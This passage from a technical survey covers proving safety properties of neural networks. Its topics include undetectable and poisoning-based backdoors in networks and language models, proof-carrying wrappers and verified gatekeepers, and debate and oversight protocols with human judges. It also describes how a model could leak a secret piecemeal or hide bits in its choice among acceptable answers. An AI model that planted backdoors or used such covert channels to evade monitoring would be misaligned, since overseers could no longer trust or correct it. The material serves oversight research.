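Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying that small changes to an input never change a network's decision. Running the prover and verifier together, as in Bellare and Goldwasser's lemma, extends this conclusion to interactive proofs. Suppose that honest training produced networks with this property, and that an efficient prover could prove it from the weights alone. The joint run would accept the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones, which lack the property. It would then detect the backdoor efficiently, contradicting the assumption that no efficient test can. The prover would therefore have to fail on almost every network that honest training produces, which is a much stronger conclusion than a worst-case result.

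The argument's weak point is its assumption that honest networks satisfy the claim. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that for the cosine networks, an efficient attacker can do better without the key than the trainer can with it. Honest networks must have the same weakness, because otherwise the attack would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The universal claim is then false for both kinds of network, so even an honest trainer cannot prove it.

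A simpler construction avoids the problem, though these papers do not use it for this purpose. A pseudorandom generator G stretches a random n-bit string into a 2n-bit string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. For any 2n-bit string y, let N_y be a network that gives a bad output on an n-bit input x exactly when G(x) = y.

- If y is truly random, the universal claim is almost certainly true. G has at most 2^n different outputs, so a random y is one of them with probability at most 2^−n.
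- If y = G(s) for some secret s, then s is a counterexample.

An efficient prover that succeeded for a noticeable fraction of random strings y could distinguish random strings from outputs of G. So if pseudorandom generators exist, almost every network N_y with a random y satisfies the claim, but no efficient prover can prove it. The honest designer has no advantage, because choosing y at random produces no certificate.

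However, a verifier that chose y itself by tossing coins would need no proof, because the claim would be false with probability at most 2^−n. Knowing how someone made a network can therefore replace a proof about the finished network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that a client could ask the company to prove that it ran the training algorithm correctly, though the client would also have to supply the random numbers or have them certified. They add that this works only if the company just provides computing power. It is much harder if the company also designs the training method.

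Later papers extend the constructions and look for defences. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide backdoors even from people who can read the weights, provided that honest training also ends by obfuscating the network, or scrambling its code without changing its behaviour. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a defender who tries to recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives as an input. An efficient defence exists if the network belongs to a class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. A strong form of obfuscation makes efficient defence impossible for polynomial-size circuits in general.

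*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Any proof would then have to be about the repaired system instead of the original network.

### Hard networks from honest training

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues is closer to networks that someone might train honestly. The first layer multiplies n whole-number inputs by a fixed random matrix with only m rows. Training sets the later layers, which may be deep but must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The universal claim here is that no two different inputs give almost the same output. The circuit C checks a pair of inputs by running the network on both and comparing the results.

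To plant a backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is nearly zero. For example, if z is (1, 1, 1), one row could be (0.9, −1.4, 0.5). The inputs (4, 7, 2) and (5, 8, 3) differ by z, and this row turns both into −5.2. Such a pair is easy to find when inputs have three entries, but with thousands of entries and many rows, finding a pair that collides this closely is as hard as the lattice problems.

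Honestly drawn matrices also have such pairs when there are many more inputs than rows, so an honestly trained network of this type also violates the claim. No efficient algorithm can find a counterexample, even with all the weights, so only a trainer who planted a counterexample would know one. Even with unlimited computing power, any test for planting has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of rows and n is the number of inputs. That is roughly 10% when there are 100 times as many inputs as rows.

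This is a hardness result for typical networks whose layers are all trained in the ordinary way except the first. However, it concerns finding counterexamples to a false claim, not proving a true one. It also does not apply to today's language models, in which the first layer is trained and nothing limits how much later layers stretch distances.

Poisoned training data cannot plant this kind of hardness, at least if the attacker changes only the labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs are triggers. If the trained model recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learnt the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same procedure. So a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn cannot get into a model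 this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success in planting the rule and the defender's success in recovering it rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the rule came from a cryptographic problem.

This is of limited help to an auditor, because the defender needs examples of triggers. If the only trigger is a particular string of 320 bits, one example reveals it, but an auditor who has no example and can only query the model has 2^320 possible strings to search. Kaneko says that recovering a rule from examples is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

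### Evidence that trained networks are easier

Verifiers often succeed on trained networks, as the VNN-COMP results show, and this is the best reason to expect these networks to be easier than the worst case. Some kinds of structure, such as a single global attention head, guarantee a fast algorithm. No theorem shows that ordinary training, with every layer trained on natural data, tends to produce hard networks.

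Most of this success involves either small regions of inputs or networks with few inputs, so it is weak evidence about a claim that covers every prompt to a large model. Gross and colleagues also found counterevidence in small trained transformers. These networks had a known explanation, yet the part of the weights that it left out still made it hard to find short proofs with tight bounds.

A researcher could narrow the question by training networks of increasing size with the same method, keeping the type of claim fixed, and recording how many cases a complete verifier has to distinguish. The verifier would soon become useless if that number doubled with every few added inputs, but these networks would be easy for it if the number grew like a fixed power of the network's size. The list of cases is also a proof in the verifier's proof system, so the count gives an upper limit on the length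 of the shortest such proof for each network. But one verifier's failure would not show that every method fails, just as resolution's failure on the pigeonhole formulas does not rule out a short proof by counting.

A theorem about typical trained networks would be stronger evidence. In 1988, Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that if the ratio of clauses to variables is fixed and high enough, almost all random k-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable but need exponentially long resolution refutations. A similar theorem for networks would have to describe how training changes random starting weights, and its proof system would have to cover the methods that verifiers use. Conversely, a fast algorithm that provably worked on all networks from some realistic training method would show that the worst-case results don't apply to those networks. Nobody seems to have either result. Bogdanov and colleagues leave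 open whether their result extends to other kinds of random first-layer matrices, let alone to trained ones.

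## Networks built so that a proof exists

The lower bound on the honest prover's work applies to a prover who sees only the finished network. Developers are usually better placed, because they may know facts about the network that are hard to work out from its weights, and they can discard any network for which they have no proof.

### Knowledge kept from the design

A small example, not taken from the literature, shows how such knowledge helps. Suppose a circuit takes a whole number x from 0 to 14 and gives a bad output exactly when x² leaves remainder 2 on division by 15. Anyone who knows that 15 = 3 × 5 can prove, without trying all 15 inputs, that the circuit never gives a bad output. If x² left remainder 2 on division by 15, it would also leave remainder 2 on division by 3, but a square divided by 3 leaves only 0 or 1.

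If 15 is replaced with the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes and the remainder is suitably chosen, nobody knows an efficient way to decide the claim from the circuit alone. The designer who picked the primes can prove it by sending one of them. The verifier needs well under a second to check that the number is prime, that it divides the product and that the chosen remainder is not a square modulo this prime. The lower bound doesn't cover this prover, because the prime is not part of the circuit.

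Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), turned this kind of knowledge into part of a product. An operating system has to run a program from a supplier it doesn't trust. It publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read, and then:

1. The supplier marks each loop in the program with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches that point.
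2. Both sides run the same simple procedure, which turns the program and its invariants into one logical formula. If the formula has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier finds a proof and attaches it to the program.
4. The operating system checks the proof once, and can then run the program any number of times without further checks.

One of Necula's example programs adds up a list of numbers. Its loop invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. This is true before the first pass through the loop, and each pass keeps it true, so a few lines of proof cover lists of every length. Necula considers finding invariants the main difficulty in general, but whoever wrote the loop often knows the invariant. The operating system doesn't have to trust the supplier, because if someone alters the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered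 program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee had already used the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) for packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. Necula reports that these filters ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters that the system interpreted line by line for safety.

None of this conflicts with the conjecture that NP and coNP differ. For leaks, as Feng and Stiller note, the conjecture rules out an efficient checker that accepts a short certificate for every model that never leaks and for no others. Proof-carrying code does not try to certify every harmless program. The operating system rejects those whose suppliers have no proof, and a regulator could treat networks the same way. The regulator would reject almost all the networks N_y built from a pseudorandom generator, though nearly all of them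 satisfy the claim. That loss is acceptable if some network with a certificate performs the task about as well.

### A wrapper around the network

Necula mentions that a supplier can also change the program to make it easier to prove, for example by inserting a check before the program reads from an array. Proving that it never reads outside the array is then trivial. The same trick works for a network N and a bad-output test J. Choose a fixed output s that passes the test, such as a refusal, and define a new system W:

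W(x) = N(x) if J(N(x)) = 0, and W(x) = s otherwise.

The proof takes two lines. If N(x) passes the test, W returns N(x), which passes. If N(x) fails, W returns s, which also passes. A verifier only has to confirm that W has this layout and run J once on s. The proof is the same for a network with three neurons and for a frontier model, because it doesn't use the weights. Feng and Stiller's trusted filter is a wrapper of this kind. Around Bollig's small network with the threshold at 16, the wrapper would change the output for only one of the 256 inputs, (15, 0). W runs J once per response.

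Even if a network gives a bad output on every input, the wrapped system satisfies the universal claim, because it always returns s. Whether the system is useful is a separate and easier question, because usefulness is an average that can be estimated from a sample. If the wrapper replaces the network's output on three of 1,000 typical prompts, the true replacement rate is very probably below 1%.

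The wrapper can also check the input. Feng and Stiller describe a version that returns N(x) for prompts in an allowed set and s for all others, so a proof about the allowed prompts extends to every prompt. This suits a form with fixed menus better than a chatbot, because checking every allowed prompt is feasible for the form.

Some outputs are hard to judge even one at a time. If a network writes a computer program, the claim that the program never deletes a user's files covers all of the program's inputs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring the AI system to supply a proof with each action it recommends. The wrapper passes the program on only if the proof is valid. J becomes a proof checker, which takes little compute to run, and the network does the computationally demanding search for a proof. If the network finds none, the user gets s.

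### When the test falls short

The two-line proof is only about J, so everything depends on J being right.

For many harms, the only available test is another network trained to recognise them. The wrapped system then provably never returns an output that this classifier flags, but the classifier may miss some harmful ones. Showing that it misses none would require proving another universal claim, this time about all possible outputs, and would need an exact definition of harm, which nobody has. A low error rate on a sample gives little protection against an attacker. If a classifier misses one harmful output in 1,000, an attacker who can provoke 10,000 different harmful outputs should expect about ten to get through. Even an exact test covers only what it can decode, so Feng and Stiller's definition leaves out any leak that no efficient decoder recognises.

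Other harms build up over many outputs. A model could leak a 16-character secret one character at a time, in 16 responses that each pass the test. The wrapper can guard against this by testing each new response together with all the earlier ones. The proof then covers whole histories, still by construction, as long as stopping at any point leaves an acceptable history. But the operator has to know which responses went to the same person, and an attacker can hide this by spreading the requests over 16 accounts.

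A model can also hide a message in its choice among acceptable outputs. With 1,024 acceptable answers to a question, the choice can carry ten bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests requiring a proof that the answer is both correct and unique. The system then controls at most one bit, by choosing whether to answer or decline.

A system that controls machinery may have no fixed output that is safe in every situation. Switching off an aircraft's engines, for example, is fine on the runway but not in the air. Ammann describes a design that uses a simple, trusted backup controller instead of a fixed output. The wrapper lets the advanced controller act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the wrapper checks once per second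 and the car keeps a steady speed between checks, the wrapper can leave the advanced controller in charge at a check only if the gap to an obstacle is at least 60 metres. The condition that the car can still stop has the same role as Necula's loop invariant, because it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

Properties that compare outputs on different inputs are harder to enforce, because no single output violates them. With the backdoor in the bank's loan network, for example, "approved" is an acceptable output, and only the answer to an almost identical application would reveal the problem. Some of these properties can be enforced with a wrapper. To make a loan score independent of the applicant's stated gender, the system can run the network once for each possible gender entry and return the average. Doing this for ten yes-or-no attributes would take 1,024 runs. The average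 can still depend on gender indirectly, through other entries such as occupation.

Enforcing monotonicity this way would take far more computation, because the wrapper would have to compare each input with all the lower ones. A designer can instead allow only weights that are zero or positive. Raising an input then never lowers the value of any node, so the signs of the weights prove that the network is monotonic. Such a network also reaches its largest output when every input is at its maximum, so one run with those values can prove that the output never exceeds a threshold. However, it can represent only convex functions, so it cannot learn a score that rises and then levels off.

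These cases move much of the difficulty from the network to the test. With a fast and correct test of single outputs, it takes almost no work to prove that the system never gives a bad output, even where deciding this for the network alone is coNP-complete. Where no such test exists, a proof about the weights would not help either, because it would use the same J.

### Training for a certificate

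Necula doubted that proving properties of finished programs would scale to programs of realistic size. He expected more from compilers that build the proof while they translate the program. Certified training applies a similar idea to neural networks, mostly to prove that small changes to an input don't change the network's decision.

One method trains the network using ranges computed by a simple form of bound propagation. If a layer's inputs can each differ from their central values by at most r, a node with weights w₁, w₂ and so on can differ from its own central value by at most (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) × r. Applying ReLU to both ends of that range gives the range of the node's output. Computing the ranges for all the layers takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Training then rewards the right answer under the worst values in the ranges, instead of the right answer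 on each example alone. Once the range of the network's output contains only right answers, it is a certificate for all the inputs in the starting range.

This can work because two networks may compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to certify. For s between 0 and 2, Wurm's expression ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) never exceeds 1, but bounding each term separately shows only that it is at most 2. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) gives the same result for those values of s. Its ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the computed output range is also 0 to 1, which is exact. Training on ranges pushes the weights towards arrangements like the second expression.

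Rewriting is not always enough for a proof. With the new expression in all four clauses of the unsatisfiable example, the ranges prove only that the output is at most 4, not that it never reaches 4. Whether it can reach 4 depends on how the clauses constrain each other, which separate ranges cannot express.

Another method limits how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If no layer increases it, neither does the network. Suppose the score for "cat" is 0.6 above the next highest. Moving the input by less than 0.3 changes each score by less than 0.3, so "cat" still has the highest score. The certificate consists of one run of the network and the known limits on its layers. The errors that compounded in Gross and colleagues' proofs about transformers cannot do so here, because no layer increases the uncertainty it receives.

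Both methods reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of test images correctly. For certificates covering changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, the best range-based methods published by about 2024 classified roughly 80% of images correctly and certified a little over 60%. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was a little over 50% and the certified share about 35%. A network prevented from reacting sharply to small changes loses some of the fine detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Such training also does not always remove the search, since α,β-CROWN still timed out on some claims about classifiers trained to be easy to certify.

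Each certificate covers one neighbourhood, so certified training makes each piece of a larger claim easier to prove but doesn't reduce the number of pieces. For claims about single outputs, the wrapper is the better choice because it covers all inputs and leaves good answers unchanged. Certified training is worth its drawbacks mainly for claims that compare outputs, which a wrapper can't easily enforce.

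### Long certificates and short arguments

A developer may have a certificate that is too long to send, like the solver proofs of hundreds of terabytes, or may not want to show anyone the weights. A succinct argument deals with both problems. The developer first publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the network and the certificate. The certificate checker is an ordinary program, so the developer can prove that the checker accepts the fingerprinted data with the same methods used to prove one run of a language model. The resulting proof is short, anyone can check it, and it need not reveal the weights.

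Different certificates can have the same short fingerprint, so a prover with unlimited computing power could find a false certificate that matches. Theorists therefore call such a scheme an argument rather than a proof. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* notes that most current research on proof systems accepts this weaker kind of soundness.

The paper also describes a way to reduce the communication that long certificates require while staying secure against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. When every true statement has exactly one valid certificate, a protocol from 2020 lets an honest prover who has all k certificates prove k statements in polynomial time, with messages only slightly longer than a single certificate. A developer could in principle prove claims about 1,000 networks with little more communication than a claim about one network requires.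 But certificates are rarely unique, because the steps of a proof can usually go in a different order, and a 2024 result suggests that the method does not extend to all problems in NP.

All these techniques need an existing certificate. The prover runs the checker on the whole certificate and proves that it ran correctly. If the check takes an hour and proving it takes 1,000 times as long, producing the argument takes about six weeks on one machine. The techniques don't help if nobody has found a certificate for the claim, or if the certificate is too long to write down, as with resolution proofs of large pigeonhole formulas.

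### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to be the main way of controlling powerful AI. They argue that even a system far more intelligent than people cannot prove a false statement, and that simple, reliable hardware can check any proof it offers, so people could use results from a system they don't trust. They want computer chips, DNA synthesis machines and other dangerous equipment to refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of compliance. They do not expect to prove much about large networks. They call the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification, and think that most powerful proof-carrying systems will be ordinary programs that neural networks helped to discover. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python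 code. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove the code correct for all numbers, not just those in the training set.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that such a guarantee needs a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. The world model is needed because most specifications people care about concern outcomes, not outputs. For example, whether a string of DNA letters is harmful depends on what it does in a body. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also argue that testing can't replace proof, and note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

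Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes and answers, criticizes the world model. Dickson argues that a proof holds for a set of symbols and that the models behind it are simplified and uncertain. The Perseverance Mars lander's software had a formal guarantee against certain bugs, but nobody had proved that the spacecraft would land. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the state of the world precisely enough to initialize such a model, or could know that a physical machine is the one described in the proof.

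Part of the disagreement is about what is being guaranteed. Dickson takes the aim to be a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may contain probabilities, so that the proof gives an upper limit on the risk. Ammann adds that a model can be reliable without being exact. If it guarantees only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and the equipment is safe up to 60, nobody needs to know the actual temperature. Such caution makes the system reject some harmless actions. She points to cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware as ways to establish which machine a proof describes.

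Under this reply, the verifier must prove a universal claim about the model instead of the network. A cautious model allows many possible courses of events, and the verifier must show that none of them ends badly. This can be just as hard in the worst case, but people write the model and can choose one that is easy to reason about, which they can't do with trained weights. The remaining risk is that the real world does something the model leaves out.

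Both sides use the example of DNA synthesis. Dickson says that nobody should expect a provably safe synthesis machine. Ammann answers that it would be enough to check whether any protein that the sequence codes for could carry a virus into a human cell. She concedes that this is beyond current abilities and would block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro, commenting on her article, proposes a simpler scheme in which a safety board approves a list of sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. The proof would cover only this check on the input, so safety would still depend on the board's judgement of the biology.

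Ammann concedes that the guarantees are not about large networks, and she doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's article, he complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood areas to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI to argue that it is important. He calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

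The British research agency ARIA says the Safeguarded AI programme it funds set out in early 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields from behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine learning this required, but the agency cancelled that phase in November 2025. ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without special funding. The programme shifted to the tools for writing models and specifications, and ARIA expects its next applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers can state exactly what counts as a bad output. There still seems to be no demonstration of the kind Hatfield-Dodds asked for, with a frontier model working behind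 a verified gatekeeper in a real safety-critical system.

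## Human judges and a second prover who searches for counterexamples

A verified gatekeeper needs an exact test for bad outputs, but only a person can say whether, for example, legal advice is misleading. The judge could also be a model that a company offers online without publishing its weights. In both cases the prover and the verifier can show the judge an output and get a verdict, but they cannot see how the judge reaches it. A classifier with published weights is easier to handle because it can be part of the circuit C.

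### Proofs that work with any judge

The sum-check protocol for the four-clause formula ended with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at x = 3 and y = 2, which it could do because it had the formula. If a person decides which outputs are bad, the verifier would have to ask that person about an output whose first bit is 3 and whose second bit is 2. This question is meaningless because a bit can only be 0 or 1. If the person answered anyway, the answers would almost certainly not fit a polynomial of low degree, and the protocol catches lies only if the degree is low.

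Complexity theorists call a judge of this kind an oracle. A proof relativises if it still works when every party can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. Bellare and Goldwasser's argument, which runs the prover and verifier together, relativises because the computer running them can pass their queries to the oracle without knowing how it works. The theorem IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and Chang, Chor and colleagues showed in 1994 that it fails for an oracle that answers at random. With a human judge, the lower bound on the honest prover's work therefore still holds, but the protocol that kept the verifier's work small no longer works.

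Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in June 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because human judgement enters such proofs as an oracle. They meant this as a rule of thumb, with exceptions where a verifier stronger than a person is available. Checking for a leaked secret is probably one exception, since a program can search a response for the secret.

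No protocol can satisfy this rule for every computation and still save the verifier much work. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that if a computation queries a random oracle, a verifier cannot in general check the result with far fewer oracle queries than the computation makes. This holds even if the verifier may question the prover, and even if soundness only has to hold against cheating provers that run efficiently. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, explain that a prover can run the computation correctly except for one false oracle answer, which may change the result, and a verifier that makes few queries will probably not check that answer.

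The same reasoning gives an explicit bound for the universal claim, although none of these papers derives it. Suppose that the network gives a different output on each of its 2^n inputs and that the judge accepts them all. The claim is then true, so the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the verifier asks the judge at most q questions, there is some output that it asks about with probability at most q/2^n. If the judge instead rejects only that output, the claim is false, but a cheating prover can behave exactly as before, and the verifier can detect the change only by asking about that output. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at least 2/3 − q/2^n. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so q must be at least 2^n/3.

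That would be 1,366 questions to the judge for the 4,096 prompts in Feng and Stiller's audit, and about 7 × 10^95 for n = 320. The bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, and it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and reads all the weights.

The bound assumes that the outputs are all different and that the protocol has to work for every judge. If a loan network can only answer "approve", "decline" or "refer", three questions to the judge are enough to establish which answers are bad. If only "refer" is bad, the remaining claim is that the network never answers "refer", which the ordinary protocols can prove without the judge. A chatbot that writes free text has far too many possible outputs to ask the judge about each one.

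### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues, in *How to Avoid Debate*, found two settings in which a single prover can still convince a verifier who asks the judge few questions. In one, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change.

Suppose that 10,000 human verdicts on passages of a long contract decide whether the contract passes, and that changing up to 5% of them never changes the result. The prover collects all the verdicts and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It then proves, with a succinct argument, that the contract passes if the verdicts on the list are correct. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, which is 40 for ε = 5%, asks the prover to reveal those verdicts, and asks the judge the same questions. If the contract should have failed, more than 5% of the listed verdicts must be false,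 so the probability that all 40 checks miss them is below 14%. Repeating the protocol reduces this probability.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single verdict would mean little. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

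The universal claim is an extreme case of a computation that is not robust. If the judge accepts all 2^n outputs, changing one verdict makes the claim false. The tolerated fraction ε is therefore below 2^−n, so a verifier that asks roughly 1/ε questions asks more than 2^n. The paper does not apply this reasoning to the universal claim, but its main theorem excludes values of ε this small because every computation is trivially robust at those values.

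Asking several people about each output and taking the majority verdict does not help here. With r judges for each output, there are r × 2^n answers, and changing just over half of the r answers about one output reverses its verdict. Those changes make up only about 2^−(n+1) of all the answers.

A weaker claim, that the network gives bad outputs on at most 1% of inputs, would be robust enough. By testing about 300 random inputs, the verifier can distinguish a network with no bad outputs from one that exceeds 1%, with 95% confidence. But this is ordinary testing and doesn't require a prover.

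*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the work needed in the robust case by letting the verifier restore the prover to an earlier state. This is possible when the prover is an AI model on a machine that the verifier controls. The restored prover has no record of the verifier's other questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. In the paper's experiment, the judge was a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the result was the majority of up to 67 million verdicts. The verifier needed about 80 verdicts for the largest case, and the prover took about 60 times as long as computing the majority directly.

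Guan and colleagues chose images for which the majority was robust, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated such a majority by sampling, without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the verdicts further or when later questions depend on earlier answers. Rewinding does not change the number of questions needed for the universal claim, because the protocol still samples about 1/ε verdicts.

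### Low-degree and signing judges

The other setting in *How to Avoid Debate* does not require robustness, but it does require the judge's verdicts to follow a low-degree polynomial. The judge must also be able to answer at any point of the finite field, not just on real outputs. The verifier then needs to ask the judge only one question, at a random point, because a false list of verdicts almost certainly gives the wrong value there, as in the sum-check protocol.

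Every judge has such a polynomial, but that does not mean anyone can evaluate it. Take outputs of two bits and write J(01), for example, for the verdict on the output 01. The polynomial's value at the point (3, 2) is

2J(00) − 4J(01) − 3J(10) + 6J(11).

A person could work this out only by judging all four outputs. With outputs of 320 bits, answering at one typical point would take 2^320 verdicts. A low-degree judge therefore has to know a short formula for their own verdicts. Someone who knew that formula could usually write it into C and would not need an oracle. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate, which would be a much more useful class.

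If such a judge existed, the verifier could again check the universal claim. Guan and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE carries over to computations with an oracle when the verifier can also query the oracle's low-degree polynomial. The sum-check prover would still need about 2^n evaluations.

In a newer approach, the judge digitally signs each verdict. Goldwasser and Kalai construct short proofs for computations with signed answers, which anyone can check without consulting the judge. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, independently use signatures to hide confidential data from the verifier as well. Neither construction needs robustness. The bound of 2^n/3 questions does not apply, because a prover would have to forge a signature to pretend that the judge had accepted a bad output.

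If the judge signs each verdict, the verifier no longer needs to ask questions, but the prover still needs a signed verdict on every output. Judging 4,096 outputs at one minute each would take a person about 68 hours, after which the company could convince any number of regulators. For n = 320, judging every output is impossible. The regulators also have to trust the judge to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep the signing key secret.

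### An opponent who names one input

A verifier can ask a second AI system to find a mistake instead of asking the prover for more evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate: two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of debate as using one superhuman system to point out flaws in another's outputs.

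In a short debate over the universal claim, one system claims that no input gives a bad output, and the opponent either names an input x or concedes. If it names one, the verifier runs the network on x and shows the output to the judge. This takes one run of the network and one question to the judge. The protocol works for any judge, so it relativises. If the opponent finds a counterexample whenever one exists, the verifier always reaches the right answer.

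The first system contributes nothing in this exchange, because no argument for the claim can outweigh a counterexample. The verifier checks any counterexample the opponent offers, so the opponent can mislead the verifier only by staying silent when a counterexample exists.

All the difficulty is now in the opponent's search, which is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists. If there are k counterexamples, an opponent that tries inputs at random needs about 2^n/k runs on average. It may use any shortcut, such as following gradients or reusing prompts that worked on other models, without having to explain why the shortcut works. When the claim is true, the opponent will have nothing to show the verifier, no matter how long it searches.

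New algorithms could change how long the search takes. Guan and colleagues mention recent claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, which were found by AI systems and are still under review. If they are correct, the exponential lower bound on the honest prover's running time no longer follows, although finding a counterexample is still NP-complete. Even then, the search might not get any faster for a large network. Written as a 3-SAT formula, a circuit with a billion gates has about a billion variables. A 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^(N/log N) steps for N variables would refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 2^33,000,000 steps on this formula, whereas trying every input takes only 2^320 runs when n = 320.

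### What silence shows

How much an opponent's silence shows depends on how likely it would have been to find a counterexample. Suppose that before the search, the verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that at least one exists. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Chance that the opponent finds a counterexample if one exists | Chance that one exists after it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 47% |
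| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A computation that Chiesa and colleagues take from Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that a large search that finds nothing can be very weak evidence that no counterexample exists. In it, a table of random bits has 2^m rows and m columns, and a row is bad if all its bits are 0. Each row is bad with probability 2^−m, so the chance that the table contains at least one bad row is about 63%. If m is 100, an opponent that reads a trillion rows finds a bad one with probability below 10^−18. If it finds none, the chance that the table contains one is still about 63%.

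An opponent that can read a real network's weights may do far better than it could against a random table. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' backdoors show that some networks have counterexamples that no efficient opponent can find, even with the weights. For these networks, a more capable opponent doesn't help unless it can break the cryptography behind the backdoor.

An auditor can estimate an opponent's success rate by planting counterexamples and counting how many the opponent finds. For example, Feng and Stiller's search program missed some planted secrets that a complete check then found. The estimate is most informative about counterexamples similar to the planted ones, and the opponent may do worse on kinds that nobody thought to plant.

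A persistent search also exposes the judge's mistakes. Suppose a person wrongly rejects one harmless output in 10,000, and always makes the same mistake on the same output. An opponent that tries millions of outputs will find one of these and win, even though the output is harmless. The claim that this judge would accept every output of the network is therefore false. Asking a second person to review each rejection would help, but the claim would then be about the two judges together.

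### Debating a long computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses a weakness of the original proposal, which allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. In the new version, the honest debater does only slightly more work than the disputed computation requires, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

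Suppose that debater A claims a result for a computation of T steps and debater B disputes it. The simplest protocol goes as follows:

1. A states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. B says whether the mistake is in the first or the second half.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step, which may mean asking the judge one question.

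A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. An honest A has to run the computation to know the correct memory contents, and an honest B has to run it to know which half contains the mistake. Each needs about T log T steps. The verifier runs for roughly the size of the memory times log T and asks the judge a constant number of questions.

If it can question separate copies of each debater, the verifier's work no longer depends even on the computation's memory size. A writes out the whole computation, B points to one wrong step, and the verifier checks only that step.

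Human verdicts also vary from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by having A state the probability that a person would say yes. If B disputes the figure, the verifier asks many people and compares their answers with it. The number of people needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in the judges' answers affect the result. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although the three researchers also published a formal version of the proof that uses different constants.

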